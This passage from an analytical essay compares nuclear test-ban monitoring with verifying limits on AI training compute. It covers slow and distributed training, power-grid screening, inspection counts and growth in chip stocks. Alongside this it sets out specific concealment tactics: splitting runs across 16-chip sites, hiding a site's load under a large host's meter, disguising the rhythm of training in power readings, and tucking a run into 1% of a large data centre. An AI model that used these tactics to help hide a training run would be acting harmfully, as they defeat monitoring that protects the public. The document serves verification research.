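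Commenters on the forum version of *The longest training run* raise a more serious problem: a developer can save a run and resume it with better chips or better methods. Starting early is then much less of a disadvantage, because the developer isn't stuck with old technology for the whole run. Sevilla and colleagues accounted for part of this in 2026. If a developer can add chips bought with new money but must keep the original methods, the limit rises from 6.5 to 10.2 months. If the methods can change too, it is much less clear that any limit remains.

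A treaty that tracks chips might prevent a concealer from getting later, better ones. Waiting would then bring only better methods, and with those improving by 50 percent a year, the limit on a useful run's length would be about two and a half years. Under these assumptions, running longer than that does not help with secrecy. Suppose a concealer wants a model in four years that would take 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. Starting at once takes about 2,000 chips. Waiting 18 months takes only about 1,700, because the better methods more than make up for the lost time. The two-year figure is a reasonable planning assumption for a monitor, but it is not a physical limit.

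### More chances to find a slow run

A slow run has to stay hidden for longer, which gives a monitor more chances to find it. If the monitor looks n times, with an independent chance p of finding the run each time, the chance of finding it at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the monitor looks once a month and has a 50 percent chance of finding the 100,000-chip run in the first table, which lasts for one look. The slower 10,000-chip run lasts for about ten looks. If each look has a 10 percent chance of finding the slow run, the monitor finds it 65 percent of the time, so slowing down has made discovery more likely. At 5 percent per look the total chance is 40 percent, and at 1 percent it is just under 10 percent. The two runs are equally risky at 6.7 percent per look. Slowing down helps the concealer only if it lowers the chance of discovery per look by enough to outweigh the extra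 looks.

Whether slowing a training run makes it harder to detect depends on how the monitor looks for it. With random inspections, it makes little difference. In one of Parshall's cases, an operator completes 10²⁶ FLOP in two years at 131 small sites, hidden among about 235,000 businesses large enough to mask their power use. If inspectors always recognize a guilty site when they visit it, 2,649 random inspections a year give them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one over the two years. To finish in one year, the operator would need about 262 sites. The inspectors would have time for half as many visits but twice as many sites to find, so their chance would stay about the same.

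Slowing a training run helps hide it from satellites once the site is small enough to pass for an ordinary building. A longer run allows more time to photograph the site, but a hundred images of the same unremarkable roof are hardly more useful than one.

Visits on a fixed schedule, by contrast, are more likely to catch a slow run than a fast one. As *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* points out, a fast run might begin and end between two inspections. If inspectors visit a data centre every six months, a 29-day run has a 16 percent chance of overlapping with a visit, while a 290-day run always overlaps with at least one. Scheduled visits help only at sites that the inspectors already know about.

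The people involved are probably more likely to expose a slow run than a fast one. Some of them, such as the researchers and whoever pays for the chips, know about the project regardless of its size, and one of them might talk in any extra month it runs. Rahman agrees that the risk of exposure through whistleblowers, inspections and financial investigations grows over time. But a faster run needs more hardware, more money and often more sites. On balance, Rahman expects some evaders, including those training the most capable models, to run for as long as the time limit allows. This is a judgement about incentives, and a high monthly chance of a leak could reverse it. Even then, Rahman calculates that runs of only six months could far exceed the proposed compute thresholds.

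The formula for P also assumes that the looks are independent, which they often are not. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a power meter at a data centre that claims to run only inference. They checked each five-minute stretch of readings for the regular rhythm of training, while the operator varied the amount of work in each step to disguise it. The hardest runs went undetected in 80 to 92 percent of the stretches. But as evidence accumulated, the test detected 68 percent of all runs within an hour, 95 percent within three hours and every one within six.

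Another version of the disguise was harder to detect. The test exposed 44 percent of runs within an hour and 87 percent after a day. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so this test would not catch them however long it continued. Each run kept the same rhythm and background all day, so a disguise that worked in one stretch tended to work in the next. However, in a small training experiment, this disguise required 93 percent more computation to produce an equally good model, which would make a slow run almost twice as long unless the operator added chips.

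Checking repeatedly also produces repeated false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 1 percent of five-minute stretches would flag an innocent data centre about three times a day. The researchers instead combined the evidence from successive stretches and raised an alarm only when the total was strong enough. They designed the rule to wrongly flag at most one innocent data centre in a thousand, however long the monitoring lasts. In 2,000 simulated days without hidden training, it raised three false alarms. It might raise more at real data centres, because an unusual but lawful workload could persist for weeks and look suspicious the whole time.

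### Finding a run before it finishes

A seismic network can detect a nuclear test only after the explosion, when the tester already has the result. Satellite images of digging sometimes hint at a test beforehand, but the seismic threshold doesn't apply to preparations. The network can deter a test or help to punish it, but it can't interrupt one.

Training uses electricity from the first day, so a large run can produce evidence before anyone has finished or deployed the model. Daley gives this as one reason to monitor training compute. In this respect a training run is easier to deal with than a bomb test, and a slow run gives governments the most time to act.

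The monitor also has to find the run early enough for governments to stop it. Suppose they need 30 days to confirm a suspicion and force the operator to stop. The 29-day run will be over by then even if the monitor notices it on the first day. Daley calls the discovery of a model that its developer has already trained and copied "information, not a warning." With the 290-day run, only the last of ten monthly looks comes too late. If each look has a 5 percent chance of finding the run, the monitor has a 37 percent chance of finding it in time, compared with a 40 percent chance of finding it at all.

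Discovering a training run early can raise a legal difficulty that a complete test ban does not have. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, a 740-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP passes it on day 74. A run meant to end just above the threshold passes it only in the last few days, and until then the operator can say it always planned to stop in time. Daley's hypothetical treaty requires developers to declare large runs in advance, but a monitor would still have to show how large an undeclared run was going to be. Requiring chips to be registered would avoid this problem, because an unregistered cluster would break the rules before any training began.

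Stopping a run does not undo the training already done. If governments halt a run of 10²⁶ FLOP when it is four-fifths complete, the operator may still have a saved copy of the weights. Finishing the run elsewhere would take another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 58 days on 10,000 H100s. If they halt it when it is one-fifth complete, the remainder would take 231 days. Daley therefore wants monitoring to continue throughout training, with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity and penalties that governments can increase in stages.

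## One explosion site and training spread over many sites

A nuclear test happens in one place, and seismologists rely on this when they locate it. A training run can occupy one building or several hundred.

### How several stations locate one explosion

Seismologists locate an explosion by comparing when the same wave reaches different stations. Suppose P-waves travel at 8 kilometres a second and reach station B 50 seconds after station A. The explosion is then 400 kilometres farther from B than from A, and the points on the map that fit this form a curve. A third station adds a second curve, and the explosion happened where the two cross. If that point is 1,000 kilometres from A, the explosion happened 125 seconds before the waves reached A.

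Real waves change speed with rock and depth, the depth of the source is unknown, and every reading contains a small error. A computer therefore tries many positions, depths and starting times, and keeps the combination that makes this sum smallest:

Σ (tᵢ − t₀ − Tᵢ)²

Here tᵢ is the time the wave reached station i, t₀ is the trial time of the explosion, and Tᵢ is the calculated travel time from the trial position to that station. The epicentre is the point on the surface above the best position. Adding stations on different sides of the source makes the estimate more precise.

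Comparing readings from several stations can locate an explosion only because every reading refers to the same event. A training run spread over 130 buildings has 130 locations, and its signals don't travel far enough for several stations to compare them. The clearest physical sign of a small site is its electrical load, which can be measured on the wires that supply it but not in the next city. A monitor therefore has to find each building separately, and the location of one doesn't indicate where the others are.

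Timing might still connect sites that train one model together. They exchange updates at intervals, and if they pause to do so, their power loads drop and recover at about the same time. Parshall considers searching for such coincidences between meters, but unrelated loads coincide too. On the campus of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), the loads of neighbouring buildings jumped within two seconds of each other 1,773 times in a week, compared with the 995 times expected by chance. Nobody has recorded the power use of several sites during a shared training run, so the idea is untested.

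### How separate sites train one model

Inside a data centre, chips normally exchange updates after every training step. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model with 671 billion weights would take about 5,000 years to train this way over links of 60 megabits a second.

Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced a way round this in 2023 called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Every site starts with the same full copy of the model and its own share of the training text. It trains alone for many steps, then sends the other sites the difference between the weights it started with and the weights it has reached. In the simplest version, every site then calculates

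new weights = old weights − α × average of (old weights − each site's weights)

and starts the next round from the result. The number α sets how much of the average change to apply. If it is 1, the new weights are just the average of all the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues found that sites could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic by a factor of 500.

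With this method, the memory at each site limits the size of the model, since each site must hold the whole model and the working data for training it. Rahman estimates that 16 H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, can train a model of about 91 billion weights. A developer with many such sites has plenty of computing power but can only use it to train a fairly small model on much more text than is efficient. A larger model would make better use of the same computation.

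The network connection matters less than it used to because newer versions of the method compress each update by a factor of about 150. Rahman calculates that 34 small sites could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in two years with connections of 100 megabits a second, which is thousands of times slower than the links inside data centres. At 10 megabits a second, the same run would need about 3,000 sites.

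Distributed training also takes extra computation. The copies diverge while the sites train separately, and averaging them loses some of the progress. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites divides it by 1.5 again, a run on 10,000 sites needs six times as much computation as one in a single data centre. Nobody has tested the method on close to that many sites, and the loss seems to be smaller for larger models.

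Developers can avoid the memory limit by giving each site only some of the model's layers, but the sites then have to exchange data during every training step. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 330 contributors' machines. Most of the machines were consumer graphics chips connected over the internet. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run, but it was still 63 percent as efficient as a data centre with H100s.

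### The gap to the largest training runs

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest completed training run over the internet with published details. The model has 72 billion weights, and training it on about 1.1 trillion tokens took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Up to 20 sites contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The sites alternated between training separately for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time. On standard tests, the model performed about as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text.

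Developers have since trained a larger model across separate sites, but only briefly. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes training a model with 100 billion weights on 48 chips in five American data centres. The developers stopped the run after about two days to save money, when it had processed 1.1 billion tokens. At the usual six operations per weight per token, that is about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of Covenant-72B's total.

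The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B's. The newest models may well have used more. Distributed runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall, and at those rates distributed runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks distributed training could work at that scale but doubts projects relying on volunteers and small companies will gather enough chips this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

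A company or government that buys its own chips isn't limited by the shortage of volunteers. It also doesn't need to match the largest models to break a rule. Covenant-72B used almost half the computation that the draft agreement on superintelligence would allow, and each site had only slightly more than the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft would leave unregistered.

Rahman concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, using only sites too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. The hardware would cost less than $2 million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. The last increase is so steep because efficiency falls as the number of sites grows. Rahman estimates that the run of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model only as good as one from an efficient run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one data centre.

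These figures are extrapolations. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then applied them to up to 250 times as many copies. The results for 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP are close enough to what Covenant-72B achieved to be believable. The result for 10²⁶ is much less certain, as Rahman acknowledges.

Splitting a run does not necessarily hide it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites, next to existing gas power plants with spare capacity. The sites would average more than 400 megawatts each, far above the size at which satellites can reliably detect them. Dividing a run among cloud companies doesn't hide the buildings either, but it creates the accounting problem that Daley describes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that such a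 run would be hard to detect unless the companies share information.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the largest runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. This is plausible for satellite detection. But a site too small for satellites to detect still uses far more electricity than most buildings, and Parshall's November 2026 study examines whether the power grid could reveal it.

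### What the power grid can reveal

Parshall starts with the smallest site worth hiding, the 16 H100s that the draft agreement would leave unregistered. At 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as some 20 average American households at about 1.2 kilowatts each. That practically rules out a residential connection and leaves about 21 million commercial and industrial meters as possible locations.

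The grid branches from power plants through substations to about 200,000 local lines called feeders, and from these to the customers. Since energy doesn't disappear, the electricity entering a branch must equal the amount that customers use plus losses in the wires. A utility can therefore calculate

unexplained load = supply to the branch − customers' metered use − estimated losses

A 16-chip site that bypasses its meter adds 26 kilowatts of unexplained load, about 1 percent of the peak load on one of a typical feeder's three wires.

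Meters are precise enough to detect such a change. On the Caltech campus, two meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02 percent of the load. The harder problem is that other equipment switches on and off all the time. At a campus meter carrying about 1 megawatt, the largest ordinary jump in a day was between 30 and 53 kilowatts, more than the site would cause. Subtracting the buildings' metered use reduced the typical fluctuation to about 4 or 5 kilowatts, so a jump of 26 kilowatts stood out, but the largest ordinary jump in a day was still around 20 kilowatts. Nobody has tried this on a normal utility feeder, which may serve more than a thousand customers whose meters record only every 15 minutes or every hour.

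Utilities have used cruder versions to find thieves. BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, compared readings from about 9,000 points on its grid with customers' meters to look for cannabis growers stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that a typical grower used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip site, and that there were about 4,000 growers at the peak. Theft fell by more than 80 percent, but the grid comparison can account for only part of the drop, because theft was already declining when the comparison began and BC Hydro had also installed smart meters.

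A careful operator would pay for the electricity, so it would appear in both the supply and the metered use, leaving the unexplained load unchanged. But if the site has its own meter, the readings would reveal the site. Only about 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, and very few of them use power as steadily as a training site does.

Parshall measures steadiness by the load factor, the average load divided by the peak. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5 because it uses much less power at night, while a training site that never stops has one close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that share held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have to check about 7,000 that aren't training sites, which is manageable. But the sample is mostly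 universities and public buildings, so the true number could be quite different. An operator could imitate business hours by shutting down half the time, but would then need twice as many chips to finish on schedule.

Neither method works if the site shares a large customer's meter. The customer pays for the site's electricity, so none is unaccounted for, and daily changes in the customer's own use hide the site's constant load. Parshall assumes that the site goes unnoticed if it uses less than a fifth of the customer's total. A 26-kilowatt site would therefore need a host that averages at least 128 kilowatts, and Parshall estimates that the United States has about 235,000 such possible hosts.

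### How many inspections it takes

Grid data can only narrow the search to these hosts, and inspectors then have to visit them. Suppose they visit k of the N possible hosts, chosen at random, while S of the hosts conceal a site. Any particular hidden site has a chance of k/N of receiving a visit. If inspectors always recognise a site when they visit it, the chance that they find at least one is approximately

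P = 1 − (1 − k/N)ˢ

Solving this for the number of visits gives

k = N × [1 − (1 − P)^(1/S)]

In Parshall's example, a two-year run of 10²⁶ FLOP is spread over 131 sites of 16 chips each. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of these sites, inspectors need to visit 1 − 0.05^(1/131), or about 2.3 percent, of the hosts. That is about 5,300 visits over two years, or fewer than 3,000 a year. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

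The operator can also choose larger sites. Parshall's results assume that each site has enough memory and a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, and that inspectors know the size of site they are looking for.

| Size of run | 16-chip sites | 128-chip sites | 2,048-chip sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 sites, 24,112 inspections a year | 2 sites, 8,239 | 1 site, 329 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 sites, 2,649 | 18 sites, 1,627 | 1 site, 329 |
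| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 sites, 267 | 174 sites, 181 | 12 sites, 77 |

Splitting a run helps the operator hide it, but not in proportion to the number of hiding places. A site with 2,048 chips has only about 700 possible hosts in the United States. Dividing the run of 10²⁶ FLOP among 16-chip sites multiplies the number of possible hosts by more than 300 but the number of inspections by only eight, because there are 131 sites to find instead of one.

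As with explosions, larger violations are easier to detect. A run ten times as large needs ten times as many small sites, so inspectors can make about a tenth as many visits for the same chance of finding one. But only two 16-chip sites could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft agreement's limit, in two years. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors would need to visit more than three-quarters of all possible hosts, or about 91,000 a year.

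The figure of 131 sites is close to the lowest possible, which makes it a hard case for the inspectors. In Parshall's amended version of Rahman's simulator, a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory per site raises the number to 298. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for the loss of efficiency would give about 400. Rahman's own estimate, which assumes connections a tenth as fast, is 4,706 sites. Inspectors could find one of those with only about 75 visits a year.

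Other assumptions favour the inspectors. If they recognise a hidden site only half the time, they need twice as many visits. Parshall also assumes that a site at a smaller host would always show up in the grid data. A very simple screen that Parshall tested, which flags a lasting rise of at least 20 percent in monthly electricity use, missed 17 to 26 percent of such sites. Adding those smaller hosts to the search nearly doubles the visits again. Together, these corrections raise the total for 10²⁶ FLOP to about 10,000 visits a year, still well within what OSHA manages. For 10²⁵ FLOP, they raise it to about 92,000, roughly three times OSHA's total.

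### More sites and more people

Every extra site also involves more people. Parshall expects a 16-chip site to need a technician for about one repair a year, so 131 sites would need a repair about every three days. If the sites are far apart, the operator needs several technicians. Keeping them close together requires fewer, but adds about 3.4 megawatts of load to one part of the grid. Electricians, internet installers and the hosts' own employees might also notice something unusual.

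Rahman considers whistleblower programmes especially useful against distributed training because a small team could run one secure data centre, but hundreds of sites need many people to buy, install and maintain the equipment. If each site had an independent 1 percent chance per year of being exposed by someone who knows about it, one site would have a 2 percent chance of exposure over two years, while 131 sites would have a 93 percent chance that at least one was exposed. With an annual chance of 0.1 percent per site, the figure for 131 sites would fall to 23 percent. Nobody knows the real rate, and it probably depends on how much the people at each site understand about its purpose.

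Rahman recommends that registration rules limit a site's memory as well as its computing speed. An evader would then need about five times as many sites, and therefore more people, to train a model of the same quality. Internet monitoring looks less promising because the traffic is encrypted and a small site can take part over an ordinary household connection.

Once seismologists locate an explosion, they know where all of it happened. An inspector who finds 16 chips in a warehouse has found less than 1 percent of a training run spread over 131 sites, and may be unable to prove that the chips belong to a larger operation. Equipment, records and staff at the site could lead inspectors to the others, but a run that uses newer training methods can continue when some sites drop out. Rahman therefore advises inspecting suspected sites simultaneously.

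### Why the method suits domestic enforcement

Parshall's results apply to a country whose utilities supply honest data and whose inspectors can enter businesses. The analysis does not cover sites with their own generators, because such sites take nothing from the grid. The estimates of possible hosts cover only the United States, and the measurements come from only a few places.

With those limitations, the method could help a government enforce a training limit against private companies. It would be little use against a government that wanted to hide its own run, since that government could alter the meter readings, use its own buildings and keep inspectors out. Rahman likewise thinks no single countermeasure would defeat a determined state, and rates whistleblower programmes as much less effective against states than against private evaders.

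Foreign inspectors could in principle replace domestic ones, but they would have to make far more inspections than arms control has achieved. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which Rahman cites as a precedent, allowed each country 18 inspections a year. In a country with as many possible hosts as the United States, inspectors would need about 150 times that number to have a 95 percent chance of finding part of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

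## A steady seismic background and fast-growing AI computing

A detection threshold remains meaningful only while the background stays roughly the same. Earthquakes make up most of the background to a nuclear test, and they are about as common now as when governments signed the test-ban treaty. The background to a training run is the rest of the world's AI computing, which more than doubles every year.

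### Earthquakes by size

The US Geological Survey's *Earthquake Facts and Statistics* gives the number of earthquakes in an average year. The figures for smaller earthquakes are estimates, because many small or remote ones go unrecorded.

| Magnitude | Earthquakes in an average year |
| --- | --- |
| 8 and above | 1 |
| 7 to 7.9 | 17 |
| 6 to 6.9 | 134 |
| 5 to 5.9 | 1,319 |
| 4 to 4.9 | 13,000 |
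| 3 to 3.9 | 130,000 |
| 2 to 2.9 | 1,300,000 |

Each step down in magnitude brings about ten times as many earthquakes. If N(M) is the number at or above magnitude M, then approximately

N(M) = N(4) × 10^(4 − M)

According to the National Research Council, about 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4 on the scale that the treaty's data centre uses. The formula gives 33 a day above magnitude 3.8, the network's worldwide threshold in 2007, and 84 a day above 3.4. A one-kiloton test in the hard rock at Lop Nur has a magnitude of 4.45, and only about seven events worldwide are at least that large on an average day.

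The US Geological Survey counts more earthquakes above magnitude 4, because its scale gives the same earthquake a higher magnitude. USGS (2016) reported 14,588 of them in 2015, or 40 a day, almost exactly the usual number. The yearly counts in USGS's *Lists, Maps, and Statistics* are similarly steady over three decades. Earthquakes of magnitude 6 to 6.9 averaged 134 a year in the 1990s, 145 in the 2000s and 132 in the 2010s. Single years vary more, from 96 in 1991 to 185 in 2011, but the long-term rate hardly changes because it depends on the motion of the Earth's plates, which no government or company can speed up.

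People do add to the seismic background. Mining companies use several million tonnes of chemical explosives a year, and that amount could rise with demand for metals and coal. Even so, nothing in the seismic record resembles the growth of AI computing.

### Why seismic thresholds have fallen

Earthquake catalogues get longer every year. USGS's *Why are we having so many (or so few) earthquakes?* attributes this to more instruments, which record small earthquakes that used to go unnoticed. USGS analysts now locate about 20,000 earthquakes a year, and an international summary that the National Research Council cites lists more than 600 a day.

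Because earthquakes don't become more frequent, improvements to the monitoring network last. The council credits the improvement up to 2012 to more digital stations, new methods for analysing seismic waves that have travelled less than about 1,600 kilometres, and cheaper computing and storage. In many continental areas, data from stations within that distance made monitoring up to ten times as sensitive. With the host's agreement, instruments at the test site itself could lower the threshold for an ordinary explosion from about 20 tonnes to about 5.

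Earthquakes even help test-ban monitoring, because seismologists use them to measure how waves travel through a region and then correct their readings of later events there. The Middle East was once difficult to monitor because it has many earthquakes and complicated rock, but those earthquakes gave researchers the data to make these corrections.

Only about 150 earthquakes a year worldwide reach magnitude 6, so a tester who wanted to hide an explosion behind a large one would have to keep the device ready and wait.

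### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold AI chips with a total capacity of 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. This figure measures computing capacity, though Koopmanschap and Barten describe it as a number of chips. Epoch AI calculates it in *AI Chip Sales* by dividing a chip's peak speed with eight-bit numbers by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips sold. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's older A100 as about 0.3.

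Not all of this capacity was running, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates for individual chips could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and the estimates cover only the five largest designers.

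Growth in AI computing capacity is easier to establish than the exact total. According to Epoch AI, the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. A January 2026 estimate put growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year. Total capacity tripled in 2025, and a November 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the latest growth at 2.6 times a year.

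If the stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. An estimate from sales gives a similar number. The stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, so it gained about 13 million that year, and a gain of 2.5 times that in 2026 would bring it to 54 million. Both results are extrapolations, so 50 million is a reasonable round figure.

This pace may not last. Companies are spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, and Epoch AI doubts that they can keep increasing that spending quickly unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. But the stock of AI chips would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat.

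### One run's share of world capacity

A stock of 20 million H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, performs 8 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. It could therefore complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in

10²⁶ / (8 × 10²¹) = 12,500 seconds

or about three and a half hours. Over a year the same stock could perform 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the run takes 0.04 percent of its yearly capacity. Because Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, the sum already allows for newer and faster chips. Training with eight-bit numbers would roughly double the useful speed and halve every time and share in the table.

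| World stock, in H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP | Share of a year's capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 million (operating, end of 2025) | 4.3 hours | 0.05 percent |
| 20 million (sold by end of 2025) | 3.5 hours | 0.04 percent |
| 50 million (extrapolated, end of 2026) | 1.4 hours | 0.016 percent |
| 100 million | 42 minutes | 0.008 percent |

If sales keep growing at the current rate, the stock will pass 100 million during 2027. The run is the same size in every row, and only the amount of lawful computing around it changes.

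If earthquakes multiplied in the same way, with 2.5 times as many each year, a seismic network would steadily lose its ability to detect small explosions. Analysts would find as many events above magnitude 3.8 next year as they now find above 3.4, so they would have to raise their threshold by 0.4 magnitude units a year to keep their workload constant. After two and a half years, a threshold of 3.8 would have risen to 4.8. At Lop Nur, the smallest explosion above the threshold would then be almost 3 kilotons instead of 220 tonnes.

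The comparison is imperfect, because using a small share of world capacity does not by itself hide a run. Monitors look for buildings, power loads and chip shipments, and a secret 30-megawatt data centre is the same size whether the rest of the world has 20 million H100-equivalents or 100 million. The share matters most for methods that start from totals, such as comparing estimates of how many chips exist with estimates of how much work they do. A 1 percent error in a stock of 20 million is 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks, so this method could not detect a run of that size.

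Growth also produces more false alarms. If a test wrongly flags one lawful data centre in a thousand, it will flag more innocent operators as the number of data centres rises. That number is probably growing more slowly than total capacity, because the sites are getting larger too. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

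A training run could also be hidden inside one of these large sites. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1 in Memphis, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken 29 days on the whole site. The largest is now Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which could complete the same run in 2.6 days. The operator could instead use 1 percent of the site for 260 days. Large AI data centres typically draw only 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, so an extra 1 percent would look like ordinary variation from outside.

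### What the other chips are doing

Detecting nuclear tests is easier because most of the seismic background consists of earthquakes, which are physically different from explosions, whereas much of the background to a forbidden AI training run is lawful training.

The five developers with the most computing power together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is probably less than half of the AI computing power in operation. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest, but suggests it is used by smaller language model developers, by companies that run freely downloadable models, and for systems in image generation, biology, robotics and social media recommendations. Many of these uses also involve training.

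OpenAI split its computing power about equally between serving users and research in 2025. In 2024, experiments used more of its research computing than final training runs did. With a million H100-equivalents, a developer could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. A monitor who detected training at such a company would learn almost nothing about whether it had broken the rules, because a violation would depend on the size of one run among many. The monitor's instruments might also be unable to distinguish training from serving users.

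### Better methods need less computation

A growing background makes a run of a given size harder to find. Meanwhile, improving methods reduce the size of run that a developer needs. If methods become r times as efficient each year, a model that takes C₀ FLOP to train today will take

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

after t years. Rahman puts r at about 3 at the present pace of research and at 1.5 under a treaty that slows it.

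| Years from now | FLOP needed if r = 3 | FLOP needed if r = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

At the faster rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take less computation five years from now than Covenant-72B, which up to 20 sites trained together over the internet.

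These rates are uncertain, and the uncertainty compounds. After three years, a yearly rate of 2 reduces the computation needed for a given ability to an eighth, while a rate of 4 reduces it to a sixty-fourth. There may also be no single rate, because researchers measure how much less computation newer models need to reach a chosen ability, and the result depends on which ability they choose. Some improvements help large runs more than small ones, so a rate measured on small models may not apply near a treaty's threshold.

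Epoch AI found that the price of using a model with a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. These prices don't measure training efficiency, because they also reflect competition and cheaper chips. But AI chips have become only about 30 percent more cost-effective a year, so even a ninefold annual fall must be mostly due to other causes. One is that developers have learned to get the same performance from smaller models.

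The effects of chip growth and better training methods multiply. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year, the share of world computing capacity needed to train a model with a given ability falls by a factor of 7.5 a year, or about 420 over three years.

### Ability that training FLOP do not measure

Computation and ability remain related as methods improve, even if the relationship changes every year. Other developments weaken the relationship at any one time, so two models trained with the same number of FLOP can differ greatly in ability.

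One is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose the larger model has 100 billion weights and took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens of text with it, at about two operations per weight per token, takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a model with 10 billion weights on that text takes another 6 × 10²² FLOP, at the usual six operations per weight per token. The small model probably won't match the large one in everything, but it can gain much of the larger model's ability with less than a hundredth of the training computation. Most of the new computation is used to generate the text, which is inference and may not count toward a limit on training.

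A rule could count the computing used to train the large model toward the small model's total, but inspectors would then need to know where the small model's training text came from, which they can't learn from a power meter.

Developers can also start with somebody else's weights. In October 2026, the best freely downloadable model on Epoch AI's index of hacking and other cyber skills was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It performed as well as the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anyone who downloads such a model gets the result of a large training run without using any chips to train it. If they then train it further, a monitor watching their chips would detect only the further training.

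Reinforcement learning after the main training stage is a third complication. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training then makes successful kinds of answer more likely. Suppose the model with 100 billion weights makes 64 attempts, each 10,000 tokens long, at each of 100,000 problems. Writing the attempts takes about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and learning from them about 3.8 × 10²², which together is less than 1 percent of the FLOP used in the model's original training. The improvement depends heavily on the problems and the scoring. For the same number of FLOP, a good set of mathematics or programming problems might greatly improve the model in those subjects, while a bad set might hardly improve it.

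Finally, a finished model uses computation when it runs. A 1,000-token answer from the same model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model reasons at length, tries several approaches and checks them, it might write a million tokens and use a thousand times as much. On difficult problems, the extra computation often produces a better answer from the same weights.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in a year in which total computing capacity, measured in FLOP, grew 2.6-fold. The estimate for agents includes memory and the links between chips, which matter more when a model is in use than a count of operations suggests. A limit on training does not restrict any of this growth.

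### Why a kiloton keeps its meaning

A one-kiloton explosion in a given rock at a given depth sends out the same waves today as it would have in 1960, and it does the same damage. Weapons designers have learned to get more yield from less material, but a seismometer responds to the energy released, so better designs don't make an explosion of a given yield harder to detect.

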